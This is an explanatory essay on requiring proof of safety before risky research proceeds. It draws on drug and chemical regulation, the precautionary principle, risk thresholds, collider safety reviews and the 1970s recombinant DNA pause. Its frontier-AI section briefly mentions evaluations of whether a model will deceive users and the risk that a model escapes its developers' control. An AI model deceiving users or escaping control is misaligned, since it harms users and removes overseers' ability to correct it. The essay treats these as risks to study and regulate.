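# Requiring proof of safety before research proceeds in biology and in frontier AI

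## The rule that safety must be shown first

Most research can start without proof that it is safe. A laboratory needs only money, staff and the ordinary permits, and anyone who thinks the work is dangerous has to make the case for stopping it. In a few fields, scientists, funders and lawmakers have tried or proposed the reverse, making the work wait until someone shows that it is safe enough. Biologists accepted such a wait for early genetic engineering, and the US government later imposed one on some experiments with dangerous viruses. Some scientists now want one for mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made, and some researchers and politicians want one for training the most capable AI models.

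The two rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear, but to different ones when it is thin or contradictory, as it often is with new research. The typical mistake is a missed danger if work continues until someone shows it is dangerous, and a false alarm that delays harmless work if it must wait until someone shows it is safe. Read and O'Riordan, in *The precautionary principle under fire*, argue that scientists habitually try above all to avoid false alarms, and that missing a real danger is "arguably far worse". That seems right where the harm would be large and lasting. But it leaves open how much useful work is worth giving up to avoid one missed danger, and much of the disagreement over research pauses is about that question.

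### The parts of the rule

A rule that safety must be shown first settles little until its details are specified. It needs to define the work it covers, which might be one experiment, a class of organisms or every AI model above a certain size. It also needs a default, which determines whether the work continues or waits while the question is open. One side carries the burden of proof, which means it must supply the evidence and loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence must be to change the default. Somebody must judge the evidence, and the judgment must be enforced, whether by the disapproval of colleagues, the loss of a grant or a prison sentence. Finally, the rule needs a condition for release, so that the people who are waiting know what would end the wait.

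The default and the burden usually go together, but they are distinct. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, gives an example from American drug law that shows the difference. Before 1962, a company's application to sell a new drug counted as approved unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator, issued an order against it. Since then, the drug has had to stay off the market until the FDA approves it. Both rules require the company to file an application, but they differ in what happens if the FDA does not act.

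Sachs, a law professor who favours strict precaution, contrasts drug approval with the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the American law on industrial chemicals, as it stood before Congress amended it in 2016.

| Part of the rule | New drugs | Chemicals already on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Sale of any new substance that meets the legal definition of a drug | Manufacture and sale of industrial chemicals |
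| Default | No sale | Sale continues |
| Burden of proof | The manufacturer | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
| Standard of proof | Safety and efficacy, with data from clinical trials | "Unreasonable risk" |
| Judge | The FDA | The EPA, under close review by the courts |
| Enforcement | A ban with criminal penalties | Restrictions, once the EPA has proved its case |
| Condition for release | FDA approval | None, since nothing has stopped |

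In 35 years the EPA restricted only five chemicals under this standard. After a federal court struck down its ban on most uses of asbestos in 1991, it restricted no chemical already on sale. Sachs blames a shortage of data that the law helped create. The agency could not prove a risk without toxicity tests, and companies had little reason to run tests that might count against them. Drug makers, by contrast, pay for trials because they cannot sell a drug without them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of AI and international law, discusses a 1995 dissent on nuclear testing in which a judge at the International Court of Justice made the related point that the party threatening the damage often holds most of the information about it.

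This is probably the best practical argument for putting the burden on the proponent, but it assumes that the proponent can get the information by trying. That assumption is reasonable for a chemical's basic toxicity, although Sachs concedes that even extensive testing may never settle the effects of very low doses. Where nobody yet understands the hazard, shifting the burden might delay research without producing any data.

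### The precautionary principle

People who want research to wait often appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which serious possible harm justifies action before anyone has proved the harm. It descends from *Vorsorge*, a principle of German environmental policy in the 1970s, which Read and O'Riordan translate as "fore-care". The precautionary principle has no single agreed wording, and the differences between versions matter a great deal here.

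The best-known weak form is Principle 15 of the *1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which 172 countries adopted at a United Nations summit. Under this principle, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. The principle does not shift the burden of proof, so a government may still have to show grounds for restricting something, though it need not show certainty.

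Strong forms of the precautionary principle are older than the Rio Declaration. In the World Charter for Nature of 1982, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the United Nations General Assembly held that activities "should not proceed" while their possible harmful effects are poorly understood. The best-known strong form dates from January 1998, when the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) gathered 32 scientists, scholars, treaty negotiators and activists at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. In the statement reproduced in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they called for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even if some causes and effects remain unproved. They also agreed that the burden of proof should fall on whoever proposes the activity, not on the public.

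The Wingspread text does not require the threat to be serious, and it gives no standard of proof. Sachs's own version requires a serious threat but deliberately leaves the standard of proof open. He thinks legislators should choose one for each field, such as no substantial risk, benefits that outweigh the risks, or compliance with a fixed list of safety requirements. Ekman's *Precautionary principle* quotes a European Union definition that partly addresses when a restriction could be lifted. Under that definition, an action that might cause harm should not go ahead while scientists disagree, but the authorities may review the matter when more information arrives.

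None of this gives the strong form general legal force. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* cites a 2010 judgment in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, in which the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach may be relevant to interpreting a treaty, but that this does not reverse the burden of proof. Ekman finds that in the mid-2020s the principle was still seldom written into law or research policy outside the European Union, and was under pressure inside it. Anyone who wants researchers to bear the burden of proof generally has to persuade a legislature, a funder or the researchers themselves to adopt that rule.

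### Whether a strong rule forbids everything

Sunstein (2003), another American legal scholar, makes the standard objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. He accepts the weak form as a truism but argues that the strong form gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. Long testing protects patients from harmful drugs, but some patients die waiting for good ones. Banning nuclear power prevents reactor accidents but probably means burning more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. If a plausible risk is enough to forbid an activity, it is also enough to forbid the ban and every compromise between them. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they consider one risk at a time and give more weight to a loss caused by something new than to a benefit they never had.

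Sachs replies that Sunstein attacks an unusually extreme version of strong precaution, one that demands regulation of any possible risk on speculative evidence and at almost any cost. Real licensing laws set a level of tolerable risk and have not caused paralysis; the United States built a highly profitable drug industry under one. This answers the charge of paralysis well, but it is less convincing as a response to the deaths of patients who were waiting for treatment. Sachs also grants that strong precaution can lead to regulation that comes "too early" or responds to a danger that turns out to be smaller than people feared.

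Another reply is to drop the rule in most cases. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, would keep it only for "ruin", meaning harm that could spread through a whole system and from which there is no recovery, such as human extinction. In those cases, the proponent would have to show safety to near scientific certainty. In all others, ordinary weighing of costs and benefits is appropriate. Their reason is that societies normally learn about risks by suffering some of them, and nobody can learn from an event that ends this process. Sunstein has moved partly toward this view. Sachs reports that Sunstein's 2005 book allowed a role for an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", so long as the cost of the precautions is not huge. Sachs objects that the principle would then almost never apply, since precautions against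 catastrophe nearly always cost a lot.

Many of Sunstein's examples no longer count against the rule if it covers only risks of ruin. A delayed drug, for instance, causes a bounded loss, however bad. But people disagree about which activities risk ruin. Taleb and colleagues include genetically modified crops and want severe limits on them, while they treat the harm from nuclear energy as comparatively limited. Sunstein uses genetically modified crops to illustrate how a ban might kill people, by making food more expensive and less nutritious.

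The narrowed rule still faces Sunstein's objection when stopping research and continuing it both risk catastrophe. For example, a halt to research on dangerous viruses could leave the world less prepared for a natural pandemic. Whether it would do so depends on what that research has contributed, which is more a question about virology than about principles. Because a critic can imagine a disaster following from almost any precaution, the rule needs a threshold of plausibility, which ought to apply to the dangers of stopping as well as those of continuing.

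### Where the burden already lies on the proponent

The strong form is already ordinary law in many settings besides drug approval. Sachs lists nuclear power plant licences, air and water pollution permits, hazardous waste sites and pesticides. A pesticide maker in the United States has to show that its product will work "without unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", and the EPA asks for more than a hundred studies and tests. Under the European Union's chemicals law, whose slogan is "No Data, No Market", a firm that makes or imports ten tons or more of a chemical must submit basic toxicity data to be allowed to sell it.

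In these cases the proponent can give the regulator something definite to assess. A drug has a fixed composition. Its maker can test it on animals, then on a few volunteers and later on many, and if it is poisonous, it harms only the people who took it. Engineers understand the physics of a reactor well enough to test its parts and calculate much of the rest before anyone loads fuel. The licence governs sale or operation, and most of the research that produced the drug or the design has already happened under lighter controls.

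A rule on research applies earlier, when the thing to be judged may not exist yet. For some experiments, making the thing is the only direct way to find out how dangerous it is, but the rule forbids making it until it has been shown to be safe. The proponent then has to argue from indirect evidence: theory, weaker versions, separate components, and past experience with containment. How much such evidence can show differs among the three fields where people have proposed rules of this kind.

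### Pathogens, mirror bacteria and frontier AI

Scientists alter pathogens, the microbes that cause disease, for several reasons. They may want to learn which mutations would let an animal virus infect people, or whether a vaccine would still work against a changed strain. Taken literally, gain-of-function research is any research that gives an organism new or stronger properties, and much of it is uncontroversial. The dispute concerns work that could make a pathogen more dangerous by helping it spread, cause worse disease or evade immunity. Supporters hope this work will give earlier warning of natural threats and lead to better vaccines. Critics fear a laboratory accident or deliberate misuse of the results. If the experiment succeeds, the hazard exists in the laboratory immediately, before there is any product.

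Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. The two forms have the same atoms and bonds, but neither can be rotated to match the other. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. Known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA and RNA with right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make single molecules of reversed handedness, which interest drug developers because the body's enzymes break them down slowly. Unlike these mirror molecules, mirror bacteria built wholly from reversed molecules could reproduce, though they are still hypothetical. Immune defences and the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria recognise their targets largely by molecular shape. The worry is that these defences and viruses would fail to recognise mirror bacteria, but nobody can test this on a living one without first creating it.

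A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of current general capability. It gets its abilities from training rather than from instructions written by its developers. In training, computers work through vast amounts of text and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers a little at a time so that its outputs improve. Further training rewards the model for doing tasks well. Developers discover many of its abilities only when they test the trained model. An evaluation is a test of what the model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer system or will deceive a user. Deployment means putting the model to use, whether with the public or inside the company.

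Some writers would regulate frontier AI models much as the law regulates drugs. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that developers should bear the burden of proving safety, and that governments should keep AI products off the market until their possible adverse effects are fully understood. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also makes developers responsible for demonstrating safety. But a check before release would come too late for some of the risk, because a model might escape its developers' control or someone might steal it before then. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) accordingly treats the danger as starting during development.

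It may also be impossible to show that an AI model is safe before training it. Engineers in older industries try to list all the hazards of a system before they operate it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls this infeasible for AI, because new capabilities and risks appear only under testing that resembles deployment. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single project to build AI of human-level generality, would place a strict duty on developers to show safety, but accepts that a watertight argument about a very advanced model may be impossible before the model is trained. Because training proceeds in steps, however, a developer can stop partway, test the model, and use the results to decide whether to continue.

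## How much evidence would be enough

Anyone who demands proof of safety has to say how small the remaining risk must be, because no test or argument reduces it to zero. Let p be the probability that the work causes a catastrophe, L the loss if it does, and B the benefit of going ahead. Under a simple cost-benefit rule, the work should proceed only if the expected loss, p times L, is smaller than B, so p must be below B/L. Suppose some research would save 1,000 lives, and the worst accident it could cause would kill 10 million people. Then p must be below 1,000 divided by 10 million, or 1 in 10,000. That limit covers the whole project, so if the project consists of 100 equally risky experiments, the probability for each must be below about 1 in a million.

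The rule treats a 1-in-10,000 chance of 10 million deaths as no worse than 1,000 certain deaths. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, argues that this can be too lenient, because sensible people are averse to risk and because human extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Kent, a Cambridge physicist, started from the British rules on nuclear waste, which do not accept a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. He calculates that, to be consistent with those rules, the yearly risk of killing everyone would have to be far below 1 in 10¹⁵, and below 1 in 10²² if future lives count.

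Others have accepted much higher risks. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have called off the first tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. Some people involved in policy on particle colliders discussed an "asteroid test", under which an experiment is acceptable if it is less likely to end humanity than an asteroid is, a chance of about one in a billion per year. These thresholds differ by a factor of more than a billion, mostly because people disagree about values, and no experiment would settle that disagreement.

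### What testing can show

The most direct evidence of safety is a run of trials without a failure. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After 100 operations without it, a surgeon can say with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 3%. Showing that a risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials.

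| Worst loss, if the benefit is 1,000 lives | Required p | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | Below 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 10 million deaths | Below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 6.5 billion deaths | Below 1 in 6.5 million | About 20 million |

The bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the real case. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same statistics to tests of AI models and shows that if trials come in groups of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, 30,000 trials provide only as much evidence as about 8,800 independent ones. If the dangerous conditions are rare in the tests and common in practice, a test record with no failures sets no limit on the failure rate in practice. Investigators also have to notice failures when they happen. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide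 for medical researchers, advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly anyone looked.

Researchers cannot run such a series when a failure would be a catastrophe. If an experiment had a 1-in-10,000 chance of starting a pandemic, repeating it 30,000 times would start three pandemics on average. Researchers therefore have to test a stand-in that cannot cause the disaster, such as a harmless strain or one part of the containment system, and people can then dispute how closely it resembles the real thing.

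Aviation has the same problem. Its design standards call for a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight-hour. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that this is a target for the safety argument and that nobody has measured it. By the 3/n rule, showing that an aircraft design meets it would take three billion flight-hours without a catastrophe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, observes that the engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either. It argues that when a decision cannot wait for such trials, the only option is to use rough probabilities drawn from expert judgement. Experts can struggle to agree on these probabilities, as they did when they tried to estimate the chance of a laboratory-caused pandemic.

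### What an argument can show

Where testing falls short, the case for safety rests on an argument, which may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this matters when the claimed risk is tiny. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the upright bar means "given that". A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe given that its own reasoning is sound. The reader wants P(X), which also depends on how likely the report is to be wrong and how dangerous the work would be in that case.

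Suppose a report estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million (one in a thousand times one in a thousand). This brings the total to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. That would satisfy a threshold of 1 in 10,000 but not one of 1 in 6.5 million. Refining the report's estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion would make almost no difference to the total.

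A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical publishing, which suggests that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. A safety report probably gets more checking than an ordinary paper, but high stakes do not prevent mistakes. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the bomb's designers had left an important reaction out of their model.

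The best remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, both would be flawed only once in a million cases, and the total risk in the example would fall to about two in a billion. Real arguments often share assumptions, though, so the improvement is usually smaller.

### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, collides beams of protons at very high energy. Before it started, some people feared it might create a microscopic black hole that would consume the Earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. CERN's management commissioned a safety review from Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), published as *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*.

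Ellis and colleagues' main evidence for the LHC's safety was that the Earth has survived similar collisions in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Earth more than 3 × 10²² times at energies equal to or above the LHC's. Ellis and colleagues estimate that this is equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The Sun, with its larger surface, has undergone the equivalent of about a billion.

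In these natural trials, a cosmic ray hits a target that is nearly at rest, so whatever it creates moves on at high speed and might pass straight through the Earth. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so their products can be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues accounted for this difference in three steps. On standard theory, any microscopic black hole should vanish almost at once, although no experiment has directly detected the radiation physicists expect it to give off. If black holes were stable but electrically charged, those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, which show no visible effect so far. If they were stable and neutral, the dangerous kinds would have stopped inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser, and destroyed these stars long before they reached the ages astronomers observe.

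Ord and colleagues thought this layered reasoning was good but insufficient. For illustration, they set the limit at 1,000 expected deaths, which gives the threshold of 1 in 6.5 million in the table above. To meet it, even if the chance of a serious flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no substantive argument for a figure that low and concluded that the report should not be the final word.

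Their conclusion depends on the chance of disaster given a flaw in the report, which they admit is the hardest quantity to estimate. A flaw would remove a reason for confidence, but it would not make disaster possible. Several unlikely things would still have to be true of physics, so 0.15% may be easier to defend than they suggest. That figure still has to be justified separately. A very small probability calculated from the physics cannot justify it, because such a probability describes the risk only if the underlying theory and calculations are right. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the CERN reviewers, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, for example.

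Physicists had already made mistakes in assessing an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York State. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* relied partly on the fact that the Moon has survived exposure to cosmic rays. According to Kent, its first version said that even a bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error", a remark that was withdrawn after he objected. A second team called its bound of 1 in 50 million safe. A risk that high, multiplied by the world's population, would mean 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubts that anyone would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He also stresses that these were upper bounds and that the true risk may well have been zero.

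After RHIC had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) also pointed out, in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, that the Earth's long survival is weak evidence that such disasters are rare, because nobody would be here to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. They used planet formation dates to calculate a replacement bound of one in a trillion per year. Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* found a basic error in that calculation too. None of this showed that RHIC was dangerous, but it suggests that flaws in safety arguments are common enough to include in the estimate of risk.

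### The value of waiting

The B/L rule compares going ahead with never going ahead. Waiting to learn more is a third option, and it may be better even when the work already passes the threshold. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) made this case for decisions that cannot be undone. Henry's example is a ring road through the forests around Paris. If the government waits, it can still build the road later, but it cannot get the forest back after building. A calculation based only on today's expected values leaves out this advantage of waiting, which economists call quasi-option value.

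In the earlier example, suppose there is a 5% chance that the organism is of a dangerous kind, in which case the work has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 10 million people, and a 95% chance that it is harmless. The overall risk is 1 in 20,000, so the work passes the threshold, and starting now would save 1,000 lives and lose 500 on average, for a net gain of 500. Now suppose two years of separate, safe research would reveal which kind of organism it is, but the delay would reduce the number of lives the work could save by 100. Researchers would then go ahead only if the organism was harmless, which gives a 95% chance of saving 900 lives, or 855 on average. Waiting is better than starting now unless the delay reduces the number of lives the work could save by more than about 470.

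The advantage of delay disappears if nobody learns anything in the meantime. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when greenhouse gases accumulate while governments wait for better climate science. A research pause is therefore much easier to defend if someone is paying for the studies that could end it.

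The argument can reverse if only the activity produces the knowledge. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give the example of offshore oil, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is enough to sell. That strengthens the case for starting on a small scale. They think environmental damage is usually different, because biologists can study a forest's plants without cutting the forest down. Research hazards can be of either kind, so the case for a pause depends partly on whether safer experiments could answer the question. Gollier and Treich find more generally that the economic case for preserving flexibility whenever uncertainty increases is weak, because other effects can work in the opposite direction.

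### The cost of a mistaken stop

Strict tests will sometimes block work that is safe enough. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. The chance of at least one failure in 30,000 trials is still about 26%. After one failure, the proponent would need about 47,000 trials in total to meet the same threshold. If the proponent cannot run that many and gives up, the 1,000 lives that the research would have saved are lost. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical certificate for AI systems, concedes that its cautious bounds could lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough.

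Kaur would set the standard of proof by comparing the harm of approving something unsafe with the harm of needlessly delaying something safe. If the first harm is 100 times as great, and safe and unsafe start out equally likely, the evidence has to shift the odds toward safety by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from a rate of 1 in 20,000 would then take about 92,000 trials without a failure.

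Using other knowledge can reduce that number. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining a clean record with whatever else is known about the risk, arguing that it is "better to be candid than conservative". This makes sense for a new drug that closely resembles an old and safe one. It is less helpful when the two sides disagree about the background knowledge, because each can start from assumptions that favour its own conclusion.

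### Whether any evidence could be enough

A rule requiring p to be below B/L can be met without certainty. Opponents of safety-first rules often object that nobody can prove a negative, but if they mean that certainty is impossible, the same is true for bridges and medicines. Such a rule also doesn't forbid everything just because any argument could be wrong. Ord and colleagues considered the objection that even dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world. They replied that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

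A more serious objection is that researchers may be unable to collect enough evidence to meet a particular threshold. Tests could establish a risk as low as 1 in 10,000 if a good stand-in exists, and two largely independent arguments might support a figure well below one in a million. Kent's threshold of 1 in 10¹⁵ per year is much harder to meet. If an argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, the chance of catastrophe given that flaw would have to be below one in a trillion, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that. Kent denies that his standards are "impossibly Utopian" and says that more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments could have greatly tightened the bounds for RHIC. But he accepts that a policy would need reconsidering if it proved impossible to apply consistently.

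If no available evidence could meet a threshold, the rule is in effect a ban. A ban may be justified when the possible loss is enormous and the benefit small, but its supporters should defend it as a ban instead of promising that enough evidence would lift it. The proponent may also be able to change the project. If researchers could learn just as much from a strain that would kill at most 100,000 people, the highest allowed probability would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and about 300 clean trials would be enough.

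## Recombinant DNA: a research pause that ended

In July 1974, eleven American scientists publicly asked colleagues around the world to stop two types of genetic experiment. The pause lasted seven months. An international conference then let most of the work go ahead under safety rules, which the US government adopted and later relaxed.

The experiments used recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. A researcher typically cut a piece from one species and inserted it into a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that a bacterium can carry alongside its chromosome. The researcher then put the plasmid into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copied the foreign piece every time it divided. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, points out that the foreign piece was usually one gene or less, in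 a cell with thousands of genes of its own.

The first doubts came from people in the field. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to warn him against putting such DNA into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed that part of the work. Two years later, researchers at a conference in New Hampshire heard that a new enzyme made it easy to splice DNA from different sources. They asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

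### What the scientists agreed not to do

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists not to give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and not to join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself independently. For experiments that would splice DNA from animals into bacteria, they asked only that scientists weigh their plans carefully.

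The pause was to last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or had adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Berg's committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee that would oversee studies of the hazards and write guidelines. It called for an international meeting early in 1975, so the waiting scientists knew roughly when to expect a review of the pause.

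The committee acknowledged that its concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". For the feared harm to occur, an altered bacterium would have to escape the laboratory. It would then have to survive in people or pass its new DNA to a bacterium that could, and the DNA would have to do damage there. Almost no data existed on any of these steps. There was mildly reassuring evidence about SV40, which had contaminated early polio vaccine. Several million people had received the contaminated vaccine without any apparent change in cancer rates, although researchers who reviewed the data in 1973 could not rule out a smaller effect.

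Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that the moratorium was "universally observed", despite widespread consternation. They had helped to organise it, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reaches the same conclusion. Fredrickson reports that Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped experiments he had already begun and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits, and that the French research funding agency imposed a similar halt through its grant reviews. The letter calling for the moratorium set up no monitoring, however, so "universally observed" can only mean that no breach came to light.

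These scientists did not always comply with safety restrictions. In 1972 NIH had begun to share certain potentially hazardous hybrid viruses only with researchers who signed an agreement on precautions, and Fredrickson reports that a number of them broke it. The 1974 pause was probably easier to respect because it covered few experiments, left the rest of the field open and had a review date.

### What replaced the pause

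About 150 scientists from more than a dozen countries met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated hazard. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four grades of precaution.

| Estimated risk | Expected hazard | Main laboratory precautions | Bacterial strains and plasmids |
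|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Researchers can assess it accurately and expect very little | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Existing ones |
| Low | A new kind of organism, but probably no great change in its ecology, its power to cause disease or how doctors can treat it | Restricted entry, no sucking up liquids by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes airborne droplets | Existing ones until safer ones are available |
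| Moderate | A significant potential to cause disease or disrupt an ecosystem | Gloves, filters, air pressure that keeps microbes in | Weakened, so that they multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Potentially severe disease or disruption | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Weakened, and rigorously tested |

Some experiments still had to wait, because the participants thought no existing laboratory or strain could contain them. These included cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make a harmful product.

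Using weakened strains was known as biological containment. Researchers would alter the bacterium or plasmid so that it could not live or spread outside the laboratory, which would limit the damage from a technician's mistake. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, promoted the approach at the conference, and one group of participants worked on designing a safer virus for carrying DNA. Suitable strains were still in development, so anyone who wanted to put animal virus DNA into bacteria generally had to wait until someone had built one and shown that it grew poorly outside the laboratory.

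The original letter had given two conditions for ending the pause, and the conference relied mainly on the second, containment. Nobody had shown that the new organisms were harmless, and Berg and Singer concede that there were "few data on which to base a scientifically defensible judgment". The participants still agreed that most work could go ahead, but with stricter precautions at first than the evidence might later justify. From then on, the burden of proof fell on whoever wanted to relax them.

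### Why NIH relaxed the rules

In 1976, NIH turned the Asilomar scheme into detailed guidelines. The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through gloves fixed in airtight cabinets. Three further levels covered the bacterium used. The lowest allowed K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown for decades. For the higher levels, researchers had to weaken K-12 further, for instance by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature, and give NIH data on its survival.

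The first major relaxation came in December 1978, when NIH lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted those it considered least hazardous. Talbot describes further changes about every three months after that. Three kinds of evidence supported these changes.

The earliest tests examined the survival of E. coli K-12. At Asilomar, two British researchers, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, presented evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. They published studies of its survival in the human intestine a few months later. In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease.

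NIH also paid for experiments to assess the risks of recombinant DNA directly. Talbot says these experiments provided part of the scientific support for the changes. However, NIH did not publish a formal plan for the programme until 1979, after the first major relaxation.

The last kind of evidence was experience. By 1983, according to Talbot, thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. By the 3/n rule, a million trials without harm would put the chance of harm per trial below about 3 in a million. But a few extra cancers decades later would be hard to trace. Most of the experiments also used K-12, so they are weak evidence about the experiments the rules had held back.

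Only some of this evidence required the paused work to resume. Anderson and Smith could study K-12 without adding hazardous DNA, and others could test weakened strains in the same way. This suggests that a longer or better-organised pause could have settled part of the question. Fredrickson says that one of the conference's working groups had already calculated how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous, but that the debate moved too fast for the participants to absorb the result.

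Only after the pause could scientists test recombinant organisms directly, gain years of experience with them, and make a relevant discovery about genes. At Asilomar, scientists had worried that a bacterium carrying random pieces of animal DNA might make a toxic animal protein. Researchers using recombinant DNA later found that animal genes contain interruptions, which a cell must edit out before it can use the gene. Bacteria generally cannot do this editing, so they seldom make a working protein from unprocessed animal DNA. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, asked how anyone could have determined the reality "without experimenting" and without taking at least a minimum of risk. *Trust in Science*, a study of research bans, identifies the same difficulty. Containment was a compromise that let scientists take some of the risk under conditions meant to limit the harm.

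### From scientists to a city council

Molecular biologists made the decision in 1974 and 1975. Berg chose the people to invite, and the organisers wrote the conference's conclusions during its last night. The participants approved them by a show of hands, with four or five opposed. One opponent was James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the pause without such detailed restrictions.

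The next day, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the conclusions as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. The committee's 14 original members were all scientists. Two lay members joined in 1976, and in 1978 NIH enlarged the committee to 25 members, at least six of whom had to know about law, public attitudes, the environment or similar fields. Each research institution also had its own biosafety committee, which from 1978 had to include at least two outsiders representing the local community.

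NIH enforced the guidelines through its grants, so it could not impose them on private companies. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached the floor of either house. Many companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. Fifty-one had registered biosafety committees with NIH by 1983, and some had asked its permission to exceed the ten-litre limit, for example to make human insulin.

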